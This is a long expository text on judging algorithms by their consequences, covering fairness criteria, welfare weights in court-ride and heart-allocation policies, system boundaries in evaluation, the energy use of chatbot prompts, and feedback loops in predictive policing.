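Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, used Atkinson's family of welfare functions to study how many questions a chatbot should ask before it starts a task. A chatbot that asks nothing has to guess what a user wants, and its guesses suit the majority. In their model, if the minority is small enough, total welfare is highest when the chatbot asks nothing, because questions take up everyone's time and help only a few.

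One test of the idea used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each wrong guess as a loss of 1 and each question as a loss of 0.3. Four questions gave the highest sum, but nine were best at η = 5 and all ten at η = 10, where a higher η means greater aversion to inequality. Everyone ends up with 7 units after ten questions, while a user who is asked four has 8.8 units minus one for each wrong guess, so anyone with two or more wrong guesses is worse off than if they had been asked all ten. The result depends on the loss assigned to each question. If it equals the loss from a wrong guess, asking about everything leaves everyone with nothing, and the best number of questions can fall back to zero when inequality aversion is very high.

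Inequality aversion can change with circumstances. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, note that hospitals normally give considerable priority to the sickest patients, but in emergencies try to save as many lives as possible. Switching between these rules at a simple welfare threshold can lead to a contradiction. The emergency rule may produce enough welfare that the situation no longer counts as an emergency, while the normal rule would produce so little that it counts as one again.

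Echenique and colleagues let a policy's own score determine how much weight the worst-off patient gets. In a simple version, the score v equals (1 − v) times the average chance of survival plus v times the lowest chance. Suppose two patients have chances of 60 and 30 per cent, and the only ventilator would multiply either one's chance by 1.5. Giving it to the weaker patient scores 0.49, against 0.46 for the stronger. If a disaster halves both starting chances, the scores become 0.25 and 0.26, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. Atkinson's formula would rank the options the same way before and after the disaster. Echenique and colleagues also describe functions that become more protective of the worst off in hard times, so their mathematics does not establish whether that protection should increase or decrease.

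### Fairness criteria in machine learning

Most research on fair algorithms compares groups of people, such as men and women, without estimating anyone's welfare. Demographic parity requires a lending program to approve the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to wrongly refuse the same share of deserving applicants in each group, and to wrongly approve the same share of undeserving ones. Equality of opportunity, a weaker version, covers only the wrong refusals. Calibration within groups requires that a 90 per cent score means the same chance of repayment in every group.

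These criteria conflict. Suppose a bank has 200 older and 200 younger applicants, gives each a calibrated score of either 90 or 40 per cent, and approves everyone with the higher score.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 90 per cent | 160 | 40 |
| Score of 40 per cent | 40 | 160 |
| Would repay | 160 | 100 |
| Approved, among all applicants | 80% | 20% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 90% | 36% |
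| Approved, among those who would default | 40% | 4% |

The scores are equally accurate for both groups, but the bank fails the other two criteria. Even perfect predictions would not give demographic parity, because the bank would approve 160 older applicants and 100 younger ones. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and equal error rates can both hold only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups that repay at the same rate.

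A consequentialist would ask how each remedy would affect people. To achieve equality of opportunity by lending more, the bank would have to approve 135 more younger applicants, of whom 54 would repay and 81 would default. If a default costs a family its home, the extra lending could harm the group it was meant to help. The bank could instead refuse 96 older applicants with 90 per cent scores, which would satisfy the criterion without benefiting any younger applicant. A better remedy might be to find out why so many younger applicants would default and offer them smaller loans.

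Card and Smith criticize fairness criteria on three general grounds. The criteria cover only the people whom a program classifies, so they leave out a borrower's children and neighbours. They cover only immediate effects, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. And under each criterion, one statistical pattern is the only thing of moral value. Card and Smith allow that the inventors of these criteria may have expected them to lead to good results, but the criteria include no way to check whether they do.

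Defenders can reply that a bank can measure approval rates this week but may never know the full consequences of its loans. A large gap between groups is also a useful warning, even if closing it isn't always right. Others think people have a claim to equal treatment whatever the results, and would reject Card and Smith's starting point.

Social welfare functions contain no information about groups. If a policy takes 10 units from each of 100 people, W is the same whether the losers come from every part of society or all belong to one ethnic minority, provided their starting levels of welfare are the same in both cases. A utilitarian can object to concentrating the losses on a minority because it breeds distrust or adds to earlier disadvantage. Someone who thinks it is unjust in itself has to add a term to the formula.

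*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compares groups by their members' welfare instead of by predictions. In an example based on German credit data, the policies that best balanced accuracy and equality of opportunity were often poor at balancing the lender's profit against applicants' welfare. With a different threshold for each group, the lender could do nearly as well as possible for the worst-off group and keep about 98 per cent of its own maximum benefit. Making the groups' welfare exactly equal left the lender with less than 75 per cent. The researchers therefore recommend looking at the available trade-offs before choosing a definition of fairness.

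### Free rides to court

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024, *Management Science*) develops a consequentialist alternative in detail. Many Americans who cannot afford a lawyer also struggle to get to court. If they miss a hearing, the judge may issue a warrant that leads to arrest and weeks in jail. A public defender's office could pay for some of them to travel, but would have to choose whom to help.

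The researchers used records of 65,193 court dates handled by the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, between 2017 and 2023. They predicted each client's chance of attending without help. They assumed that everyone who got a ride would attend and that rides cost $5 a mile each way. They then ranked clients by how much a ride would raise their chance of attending per dollar spent.

This ranking produces the most court appearances for the money, but it favours people who live near the courthouse. A client two miles away costs $20 and one eight miles away costs $80, so helping one distant client takes as much money as helping four nearby ones. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than White clients, so with a budget of $50,000 a year, the office would spend an average of $6.86 on each White client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client.

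The researchers then asked how much attendance people would give up to reduce such gaps. They surveyed 297 Americans whose sex, age and ethnicity roughly matched the adult population's. Respondents read about an invented town with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, in which Black clients lived farther from court, and chose among five ways to divide the budget. A large majority accepted lower attendance in return for more spending on Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both preferred roughly equal spending, but opinions varied widely within each party.

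Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn such preferences into a utility function. When the only concern about groups is spending, it is

U(π) = average of r − Σ λ_g × |s_g − s|

The policy π gives the probability that each type of client gets a ride, and r is the value of a client's outcome. In a simple version, r is 1 if the client attends and 0 otherwise. Average spending per client is s overall and s_g for group g, and the upright bars give the absolute value of the gap between them. The weight λ_g sets the penalty for each dollar of that gap.

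Suppose two equally large groups live near and far from court. Policy A produces 90 extra court attendances per 1,000 clients and spends $7 on each near client and $3 on each far client. Policy B produces 80 and spends $5 on everyone. Each group is $2 from the average under A, so the penalty is 4λ, where λ is the weight given to unequal spending. A scores 0.090 − 4λ and B scores 0.080, so B is better when λ is above 0.0025. Someone with a λ above that level would give up ten attendances per 1,000 clients to equalize spending between the groups.

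To find the best policy, the researchers use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. The program chooses the probability of a ride for each type of client, within the budget. The penalty uses the absolute value of each group's spending gap, which doesn't fit this format, so the researchers add a new variable for each group that must be at least as large as the gap in either direction. The program subtracts this variable from the score, so maximising the score shrinks the variable to exactly the size of the gap. An ordinary computer solved test problems with 1,000 types of client and ten groups in one or two seconds.

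When the office does not know how well rides work, it can learn by trying different kinds of help and gradually favouring those that do best. In one set of simulations with an average budget of $5 per client, the most successful learning method spent $3.36 less than average on Vietnamese clients. A mild parity penalty reduced that gap to $2.21.

The framework shows the trade-off but does not explain why equal spending matters. Five dollars per client pays for rides for one in four clients who live near, but only one in 16 who live far away. Equal spending would still leave Vietnamese clients with fewer rides if they lived farther away, and might reduce the total number of people who avoid jail. An office that cared about equal chances of avoiding jail would need a different penalty.

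The assumption that a ride guarantees attendance is also too optimistic. In an earlier draft, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) cited research suggesting that offering rides to everyone may not improve average attendance. In the published version, they acknowledge that the law may forbid using race to allocate rides. They also acknowledge that persuading judges to stop issuing warrants for missed hearings might reduce jail time more simply and effectively, an option that a survey about dividing a ride budget would not reveal.

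### Whether surveyed preferences can justify a policy

Choosing how much weight to give equality is unavoidable, since ignoring spending gaps amounts to setting that weight, λ, to zero. Asking the public is more open than leaving the choice to a programmer, and respondents who have no stake in the outcome may be more impartial than officials. But people can prefer something unjust. If most respondents had wanted to spend less on Black clients out of prejudice, few people would think this justified doing so. A consequentialist can treat the answers as evidence about what matters, but has to ask whether respondents understood the choice and what their reasons were.

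It also matters whom researchers ask. The 297 respondents resembled the American public in some ways, but had not necessarily faced jail for missing a hearing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that developers often train chatbots on the pooled judgements of contractors who do not represent society.

Combining the answers brings back the problem of adding up welfare. If 60 people want λ to be 0 and 40 want it to be 0.01, the median is 0 and the average is 0.004, a value nobody in the group asked for. Neither figure is neutral, since the office would choose policy A in the example above if it used the median and policy B if it used the average.

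In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used weights from a survey to design a complete policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They asked 26 people from academic communities about 40 questions each. The questions asked them to compare possible results of the allocation system, such as one with more years of life gained and another with more transplants for disadvantaged patients. On average, years of life gained received 37 per cent of the weight, survival on the waiting list 28 per cent, and the two measures of access for disadvantaged patients about 10 per cent each. The weights predicted 76 per cent of people's answers to further questions.

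In a simulation based on records from 2019, a policy designed to maximise the weighted score achieved 95 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 66 per cent for the existing system. The researchers used the same weights to design the policy and to judge it, so the scores cannot show that the weights are right. But the new policy also did better on five of the six individual measures, raising the predicted gain per donated heart from 4.5 to 10.1 years. It did worse only on distance, with hearts travelling an average of 731 miles instead of 610. If the simulation is accurate, almost any reasonable set of weights would favour the new policy, so the views of 26 academics are enough to identify it. The court rides are a harder case because spending more equally means that more people miss their hearings, and the decision depends on the weights that respondents disagreed about.

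## Drawing the system boundary

A social welfare function adds up the welfare of the people an evaluator includes, and consequentialism gives no reason to leave anyone out. Effects on strangers matter as well as effects on customers, and so do effects a hundred years from now. But nobody can trace every effect, so each evaluation has a system boundary, which separates the people, effects, places and times it counts from those it leaves out.

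The verdict on an algorithm can depend on where we stop tracing its consequences, as it did for the bank's small-business loan. Suppose a welfare office buys software that flags 1,000 claimants a year for possible fraud. Investigators find that 300 of them were overpaid and recover £2,000 from each. The software and the investigations cost £250,000.

| Who the evaluation adds | Effect on them | Running total |
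|---|---|---|
| The office | £600,000 recovered, £250,000 spent | +£350,000 |
| 700 people flagged by mistake | £400 of hardship each while their payments stop | +£70,000 |
| 300 people who repay | £600,000 lost | −£530,000 |
| Other honest claimants | £1 million gained, if checks on fraud keep voters willing to fund benefits | +£470,000 |

An evaluator would keep the software unless they stopped at the third row. Many people would refuse to count that row, because the 300 had no right to the money. A utilitarian has to count it, because everyone's welfare matters. They can therefore justify catching fraud only by its wider effects, such as those in the fourth row.

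This boundary grows by including more people, but evaluators also draw boundaries in other ways. A boundary around a component includes only the model and its errors. One around an organisation includes the office's staff and budget but excludes the food bank that feeds claimants whose payments have stopped. A geographic boundary may end at the national border, even if the people who labelled the data live abroad. Evaluators may also draw a boundary by kind of effect, for example by including financial effects but leaving out fear.

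### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists learn early to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice called abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads researchers who try to make algorithms fair, and describe five traps.

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they do not model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, researchers ask only how well a model predicts its labels. In the data frame, they also ask where the inputs and labels came from and how results differ between groups. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output. A bail score belongs to the first two frames, but a defendant cares whether the judge orders release, bail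 or detention. Judges may follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others, so a developer who studies only the score cannot guarantee fair results.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) cites research finding that Kentucky's introduction of risk scores benefited White defendants more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Suppose rural courts see 90 White and 10 Black defendants, city courts see 50 of each, and the score leads rural judges to release an extra 20 per cent of their defendants and city judges an extra 5 per cent. Even if every judge treats both races alike, the release rate rises by about 15 percentage points for White defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants. An audit of the score or of any one judge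 would find no fault.

Weerts points out in *Science and Technology Studies* that the same thing can happen when several programs work together. Suppose an employer uses two tests, each of which passes half of all men and half of all women. If both tests pass the same men but select women independently of each other, half of the men pass both tests and only a quarter of the women do.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) treats the common assumption that a fairer model must be less accurate as an example of the framing trap. Suppose prejudiced loan officers recorded 20 reliable Black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that approves all 20 is right about every one of them, but researchers who test it against those records will count 20 errors.

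Selbst and colleagues advise researchers to put at least one technical element and one social element, such as the judge, inside the boundary. They accept that including everything would remove the benefits of abstraction. Their advice is practical, but it leaves open which social element to include. A developer may follow it by modeling the judge and still leave out the landlord who evicts a jailed tenant.

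The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting that differs from the one its designers intended. Selbst and colleagues cite anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa, partly because its engineers had not considered how villagers would share generators or pay for electricity.

The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. An employer may legally fire a woman for theft but not because of her race, though she loses her job either way. A definition based only on who loses a job cannot distinguish the two cases. Consequentialists can distinguish them by also considering what happens in a society where employers may fire people for their race.

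The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. A dangerousness score may lead judges to care more about preventing crime and less about other purposes of a sentence, such as rehabilitation. Finally, the solutionism trap is forgetting that the best solution may involve no new technology. An evaluator who starts with the software and works outwards may never consider doing without it, just as a court that compares only risk scores may never consider text-message reminders.

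The harm researchers fear also shapes where they draw the system boundary. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three fields. AI safety researchers fear human extinction and consider long periods and society as a whole. Fair machine learning researchers fear inequality and mostly study individual models. Researchers working on robots and driverless cars fear accidents and often model one encounter at a time, such as a lane change. Modelling a single encounter leaves out the extra traffic if driverless cars lead people to travel more.

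### The organisation around the algorithm

Narayanan goes further, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He considers it a category error to call an algorithm fair, because only the whole decision-making system can be fair or unfair. He wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which software and staff carry out policies together.

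An audit that tests hiring software only for bias can miss whether the software works and who is subjected to it. Vendors commonly advertise that their products have passed bias tests, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Software that scored applicants at random would pass most bias tests. One program that rated video interviews gave much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video. Employers also use such tools mainly for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mostly on poorer people. Comparing groups within one employer's applicants would not reveal this disparity.

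A boundary can also hide an option by treating something as fixed. Suppose a council has £1 million for aid that costs £1,000 a person, and a model to find the neediest applicants would cost £300,000. With the model, the council can help 700 people, of whom 80 per cent (560) are among the neediest. Without it, the council can help 1,000 people, of whom 60 per cent (600) are among the neediest. The model improves the selection, but the council helps 40 fewer of the neediest people if it buys it. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that spending on wider access can do more good than spending on prediction.

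Similarly, studies of bail often take the number of people in jail as given and compare tools at that number. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson instead asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents thought even short jail stays were so bad that, according to the study, no existing risk score can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. The result depends on how well people can imagine jail, but it takes into account the harm of jail to the people detained, which the other comparisons leave out.

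Narayanan's argument is strongest where staff have discretion, as judges do, and weaker where software acts by itself, as when the hospital's spending forecasts put some patients forward automatically. He accepts that statistical tests can serve as a warning, and that public pressure over biased results has led companies to drop or repair some tools. He also admits that it is hard to test whether such repairs delay deeper reform.

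### Ulrich's twelve questions

An organisation has no natural boundary either, since its decisions affect families, neighbours and other organisations. In the 1980s the Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics, a set of questions about where people have drawn a boundary. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, explain that every plan is partial in both senses of the word, because it considers only some of the relevant facts and serves some people better than others.

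| Source of | Who is involved | What is at stake | What is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as success? |
| Power | Who decides? | What does the decision-maker control? | What lies outside that control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What expertise is relevant? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | How can those people challenge the planners' assumptions? | How can people with different worldviews reach agreement? |

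People should answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. Ulrich writes in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* that the two answers usually differ, and that each difference is a sign of an unresolved boundary.

In the 2010s, Dutch tax officials used software to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Some had to repay large sums because of small mistakes in their paperwork. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Narayanan blames such failures largely on the lack of any real chance to appeal.

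A fraud office might measure success by the money it recovers. If it should aim for correct payments, it should also look for people who receive too little, whom a fraud detector will never find. The office controls when payments stop, so it could wait until someone has checked the flag. Its experts may be data analysts and investigators, although benefits advisers know which questions on the form people misread. The office may treat a caseworker's review as its guarantee against mistakes, but the guarantee is weak if the caseworker sees only a "high risk" label without reasons. If nobody in the office speaks for accused parents, they need an independent adviser and an appeal they can win.

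Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, propose building such knowledge into the design. Developers and affected people would work together to diagram what they think causes the problem. An official might blame false claims on dishonesty, while a claimant might blame working hours that change every week. If the claimant is right, simpler reporting might prevent more wrong payments than a detector would.

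Ulrich's questions can expose an omission but do not measure it. Officials who answer on behalf of claimants may also get the answers wrong. A student who tried the questions in interviews commented under Ulrich's article that people liked the idea but found the wording hard to understand.

### Boundaries in hazard analysis

Safety engineers who use System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) have a more definite rule, which is to draw the boundary around what somebody can control. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed STPA for complex technical systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of builders repairing a roof, who can put up a fence to stop workers from falling off that roof but not off the neighbour's.

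An analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with instructions passing down and information passing back up. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, such as one that comes too late or not at all, and then works out how each could happen. In the welfare office, stopping a payment would be an unsafe control action if nobody had yet checked the flag.

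This boundary limits what the builders can fix, but a consequentialist should not use it to limit whose welfare counts. If a tile falls into the neighbour's garden and injures someone, the injury is a loss even though the builders control nothing there.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and software that makes pictures for film storyboards. They drew the boundaries around processes, such as collecting data or using the finished tool, because developers said they had little control over what a model learned. For the storyboard software, "use of the platform" was too vague a boundary, so they chose the process of making and publishing one storyboard, in which an artist controls the prompts and decides whether to publish.

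The sepsis study found that a doctor could make a wrong diagnosis by trusting the model too much or misreading its warning, even if the model performed acceptably. A test of the model alone could miss this hazard. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the warning, the software in effect controls the doctor, rather than the other way round. The analysis of the picture software also found that model developers often had no way to report problems to the people who had collected the data.

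These studies show that engineers can apply STPA to AI, but Rismani and colleagues did not test whether it prevents more harm than other methods. They also acknowledge that results depend on the analyst, who may still choose to leave social factors out.

### The energy behind one chatbot prompt

With energy, it is possible to measure how much a boundary matters. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated the electricity behind the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. They did so twice, in watt-hours (Wh):

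| Source of energy use | Narrow boundary | Fuller boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | left out | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The fuller total is 2.4 times the narrow one and would run a television for about nine seconds. Only 0.10 Wh of the 0.14 Wh difference comes from counting more equipment. The rest arises because the narrow figure covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres.

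Even the fuller boundary leaves out training. Google also excludes users' devices and outside networks because it does not control them. The Decoder notes that traffic between machines inside the data centre, which Google treats as negligible for text, could matter more for complex requests.

Google reports the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average. The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt, but total energy use depends on the average. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten long ones use 5 Wh each, the average is 0.72 Wh, three times the median.

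The carbon figure depends on another boundary. Elsworth and colleagues estimate emissions of 0.03 grams per prompt, using a "market-based" method that credits Google for the clean electricity it buys. That method gives 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, whereas the average for the local grids was 345 grams. With the grid average, a prompt would cause about 0.09 grams. Windows Central reports that the researchers Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao think Google should have used local emissions. A consequentialist would want a third figure, based on which power stations generate more because of the prompt and whether Google's purchases led to clean power that would not otherwise have been built.

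Ren also objects to Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres. According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, he complains that Google counted only water used at its own sites and compared it with the highest total in his research, which included indirect use. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replies that an article repeating such criticism never gave a number for the missing water. If power stations use 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, including their water brings the total to roughly 1 millilitre, which is nearly four times Google's figure but a fiftieth of the 50 millilitres in the older estimate. Ren is right that the comparison was unfair, but a fair one would still show a large difference.

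To include training and manufacture, evaluators can borrow life-cycle assessment, a method that follows a product from raw materials to disposal. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, propose a formula that amounts to this:

cost per prompt = cost of answering + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) ÷ all prompts in the model's lifetime

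The last term depends heavily on how much people use the model. PC Gamer reports that training Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, though that total may include some use of the finished model. Spread over 100 billion prompts, the total adds 0.2 grams to each, more than six times Google's figure for answering one. The added amount falls to 0.02 grams if the model answers a trillion prompts.

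Making hardware can cause as many emissions as powering it. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) recounts that training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, caused 24.7 tonnes of emissions from direct energy use and 50.5 tonnes over the full life cycle. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts the total for a much smaller French model at 21.1 tonnes, split almost equally between making the hardware and running it. Manufacturing had such a large share partly because generating electricity in France emits little carbon.

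The choice of system boundary can change a decision about when to replace equipment. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that leading AI hardware becomes 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Suppose an old chip causes 100 kilograms of emissions a year, a new one does the same work for 71, and making the new one causes 60. The new chip takes about two years to save as much as its manufacture emitted. On a grid that emits a fifth as much carbon per unit of electricity, it takes more than ten.

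Fernandez and colleagues also stress the functional unit, the amount of useful service that an evaluator compares. A prompt is a poor unit if one model needs four prompts to finish a task and another needs one. At 0.24 Wh a prompt, the first model uses 0.96 Wh for the task. The second uses less energy even if its one prompt takes three times as much, or 0.72 Wh.

Greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use, because cheaper services attract more use. Economists call this the rebound effect. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. If the number of prompts had grown 50-fold, their total energy use would have risen by about half. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels in 2025, even though its data centres had become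 more efficient. These figures do not show how large the rebound was, because demand for AI would have grown even without the efficiency gains.

United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* gives figures for single prompts alongside a projection that the world's data centres will need about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Ten billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use less than 1 terawatt-hour a year. The energy used by a typical text prompt is therefore almost no guide to the growth of the industry, which also trains models, generates video and runs services unrelated to chatbots.

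The right boundary depends on who is deciding what. Someone deciding whether to send one more prompt can mostly ignore training that has already happened, but a company deciding whether to train another model has to count that training. Both should count benefits too, since a prompt that saves a car journey reduces emissions overall.

### Whose interests count

Emissions cross borders, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count harm abroad. In 2017 the US government began to count mainly the climate damage within the United States, which cut its estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide to about a seventh of the earlier global figure. Utilitarians reject this boundary because they give the same harm equal weight in any country. Others think governments have special duties to their own citizens. Utilitarians can accept that each government should usually look after its own people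 if that works best, but it works badly for pollution that harms people in other countries.

People who never use a system may have more at stake than its users. Narayanan cites a study of scarce Covid vaccines which argued that vaccinating the most socially active people would save far more lives than vaccinating the oldest. The argument works only if the evaluation counts the people whom the vaccinated would otherwise have infected. Narayanan adds that such a policy would face other objections, including that there is a duty to protect the frail.

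Evaluators can also easily leave out the workers who label data and moderate content. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Even if the pay was better than the local alternatives, an evaluator should also compare the work with the same work at higher pay and with proper counselling, which would add little to the cost of a chatbot.

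Jeremy Bentham thought that animals matter morally because they can suffer, and most utilitarians since have agreed. Suppose a poultry farm installs cameras that detect sick hens. The hens benefit if the farmer treats them sooner, but if the farmer uses the cameras to keep more hens in the same shed, profits may rise while the hens' lives get worse. An evaluation that counts only farmers and shoppers could favour the crowded shed. Hens cannot speak for themselves, so somebody has to speak for them, and Ulrich's question about who does so covers non-human nature as well as future generations.

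AI systems would also count if things could go well or badly for them. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether that is possible, and a chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence because it learned from what people write about their own. An evaluator could multiply the possible welfare by the probability that it exists. But if each of a billion running copies has a one in a thousand chance of being able to suffer, the expected number that can suffer is a million, so a guess that nobody can check might outweigh everything else. One cautious response is to take precautions that require little effort and look for better evidence before giving such a number much weight in a decision.

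### Rules for where to stop

Accountants ignore items that are too small to matter, a test called materiality. Elsworth and colleagues used this test to help choose which energy sources to measure. It saves effort, but an evaluator needs a rough estimate of an effect before calling it small. Small omissions also add up. With a 5 per cent threshold, an evaluator would omit twenty effects that each equal 4 per cent of the measured total, although together they equal 80 per cent of that total.

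Control is a poor basis for deciding which consequences to count, because an organisation that counted only what it controlled could improve its record by paying a contractor to do the harmful part. Control is still a good basis for assigning tasks, since people cannot fix what they cannot influence.

Foreseeability suits consequentialists who judge acts by their expected results, provided that "foreseeable" means what the available evidence would have shown, as with the bank's probabilities. Since the Dutch scandal, it has been foreseeable to any welfare office that stopping payments because of a flag may ruin innocent families.

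A consequentialist should mainly ask whether a wider boundary would change the decision. Suppose one chatbot prompt saves a nurse ten minutes, worth £4. At 25p per kilowatt-hour, the 0.24 Wh of electricity it uses costs 0.006p, and even a thousand times as much would cost only 6p, so the clinic can ignore the dispute about data-centre networks. A town council deciding whether to allow a new data centre has to consider it, because the strain on local water and power might determine its decision. The welfare office should not stop at a gain of £70,000 either, because the next effect on the list is worth £600,000.

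This test requires some idea of what lies outside the boundary, which is one reason to consult the people outside it. The test also cannot determine whose interests count. If a farmer gives hens' interests no weight, including them will never change a decision. Ulrich concludes that no method can identify the right boundary, and that the choice is a question of legitimacy. That is plausible for disputes about whose interests count. But if an office cares about its claimants and leaves out a harm to them that would reverse its decision, it has made a mistake by its own standards.

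## Feedback, delayed effects and effects at scale

An evaluator who assumes that everything inside the system boundary will stay the same will get the wrong answer, even if the boundary is wide. Most tests score a model on a fixed set of past cases. In Card and Smith's policy formula, each state of the world depends on what the policy did in the previous state, so a rule that suits today's population may not suit the population it creates. An algorithm can distort the data it learns from, change the people it assesses, lead them to behave differently, or repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used.

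### Patrols that generate their own data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Some records come from residents' calls to the police, and others from crimes that officers find on patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the software learns from crimes that its own patrols find.

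In one model, an urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for crimes recorded in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and the only police officer patrols the matching district. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it. A district with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which add to its record.

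If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn's final mix of colours still depends on luck and on the starting balls, so it is not a reliable sign that the rates are equal. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to district A and 11 per cent of visits to district B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100 per cent over time.

The speed depends on how much history the software uses. Suppose a larger force makes 1,000 patrols a month, splitting them equally at first and then according to the crimes its patrols found in the previous month.

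| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 37 | 31 | 969 | 3 | 107 |

Judging by the records, B has 34 times as much crime as A by month 37, although its true rate is only 10 per cent higher. If the software instead kept every record, starting with 100 from each district, B's share of patrols would take about 11 years to reach 60 per cent.

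An evaluator who counted crimes found would see a slight improvement, from 105 a month to 110. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would put 52 per cent of them in B. A consequentialist would send patrols where they prevent the most harm. That might require a different split, but the consequentialist would still need to know how much crime there is in A.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. Two districts started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents, and estimates of actual drug use implied that the first should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. In the model, the first district ended up with all the patrols. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

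Their correction discards some of the records of crimes that patrols find, and a larger share where patrols go more often. In month 13 above, it would keep 76 per cent of the records from A and 24 per cent of those from B. That leaves about 18 and 20 crimes, which restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. A city can do this without changing the software, because the correction only filters the data that goes into it.

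The correction works only if the crimes that officers find and residents report reflect the true rates. If residents of one district rarely call the police, or officers there search more people, the error stays in the data. The method also discards almost two thirds of the records from month 13, and it can't recover anything about a district that no patrol visits.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol, a well-known predictive system, with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Earlier studies of bias had lacked this baseline. Both methods produced feedback in simulations of 300 days of policing in Baltimore. PredPol was on average the most accurate in seven of eight settings, and in five of the eight it divided police most evenly between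 Black and White neighbourhoods. They warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. However, the gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods, one of the study's measures, usually changed fastest under a short-memory version of hot spots policing. In some settings the feedback sent more police to White neighbourhoods.

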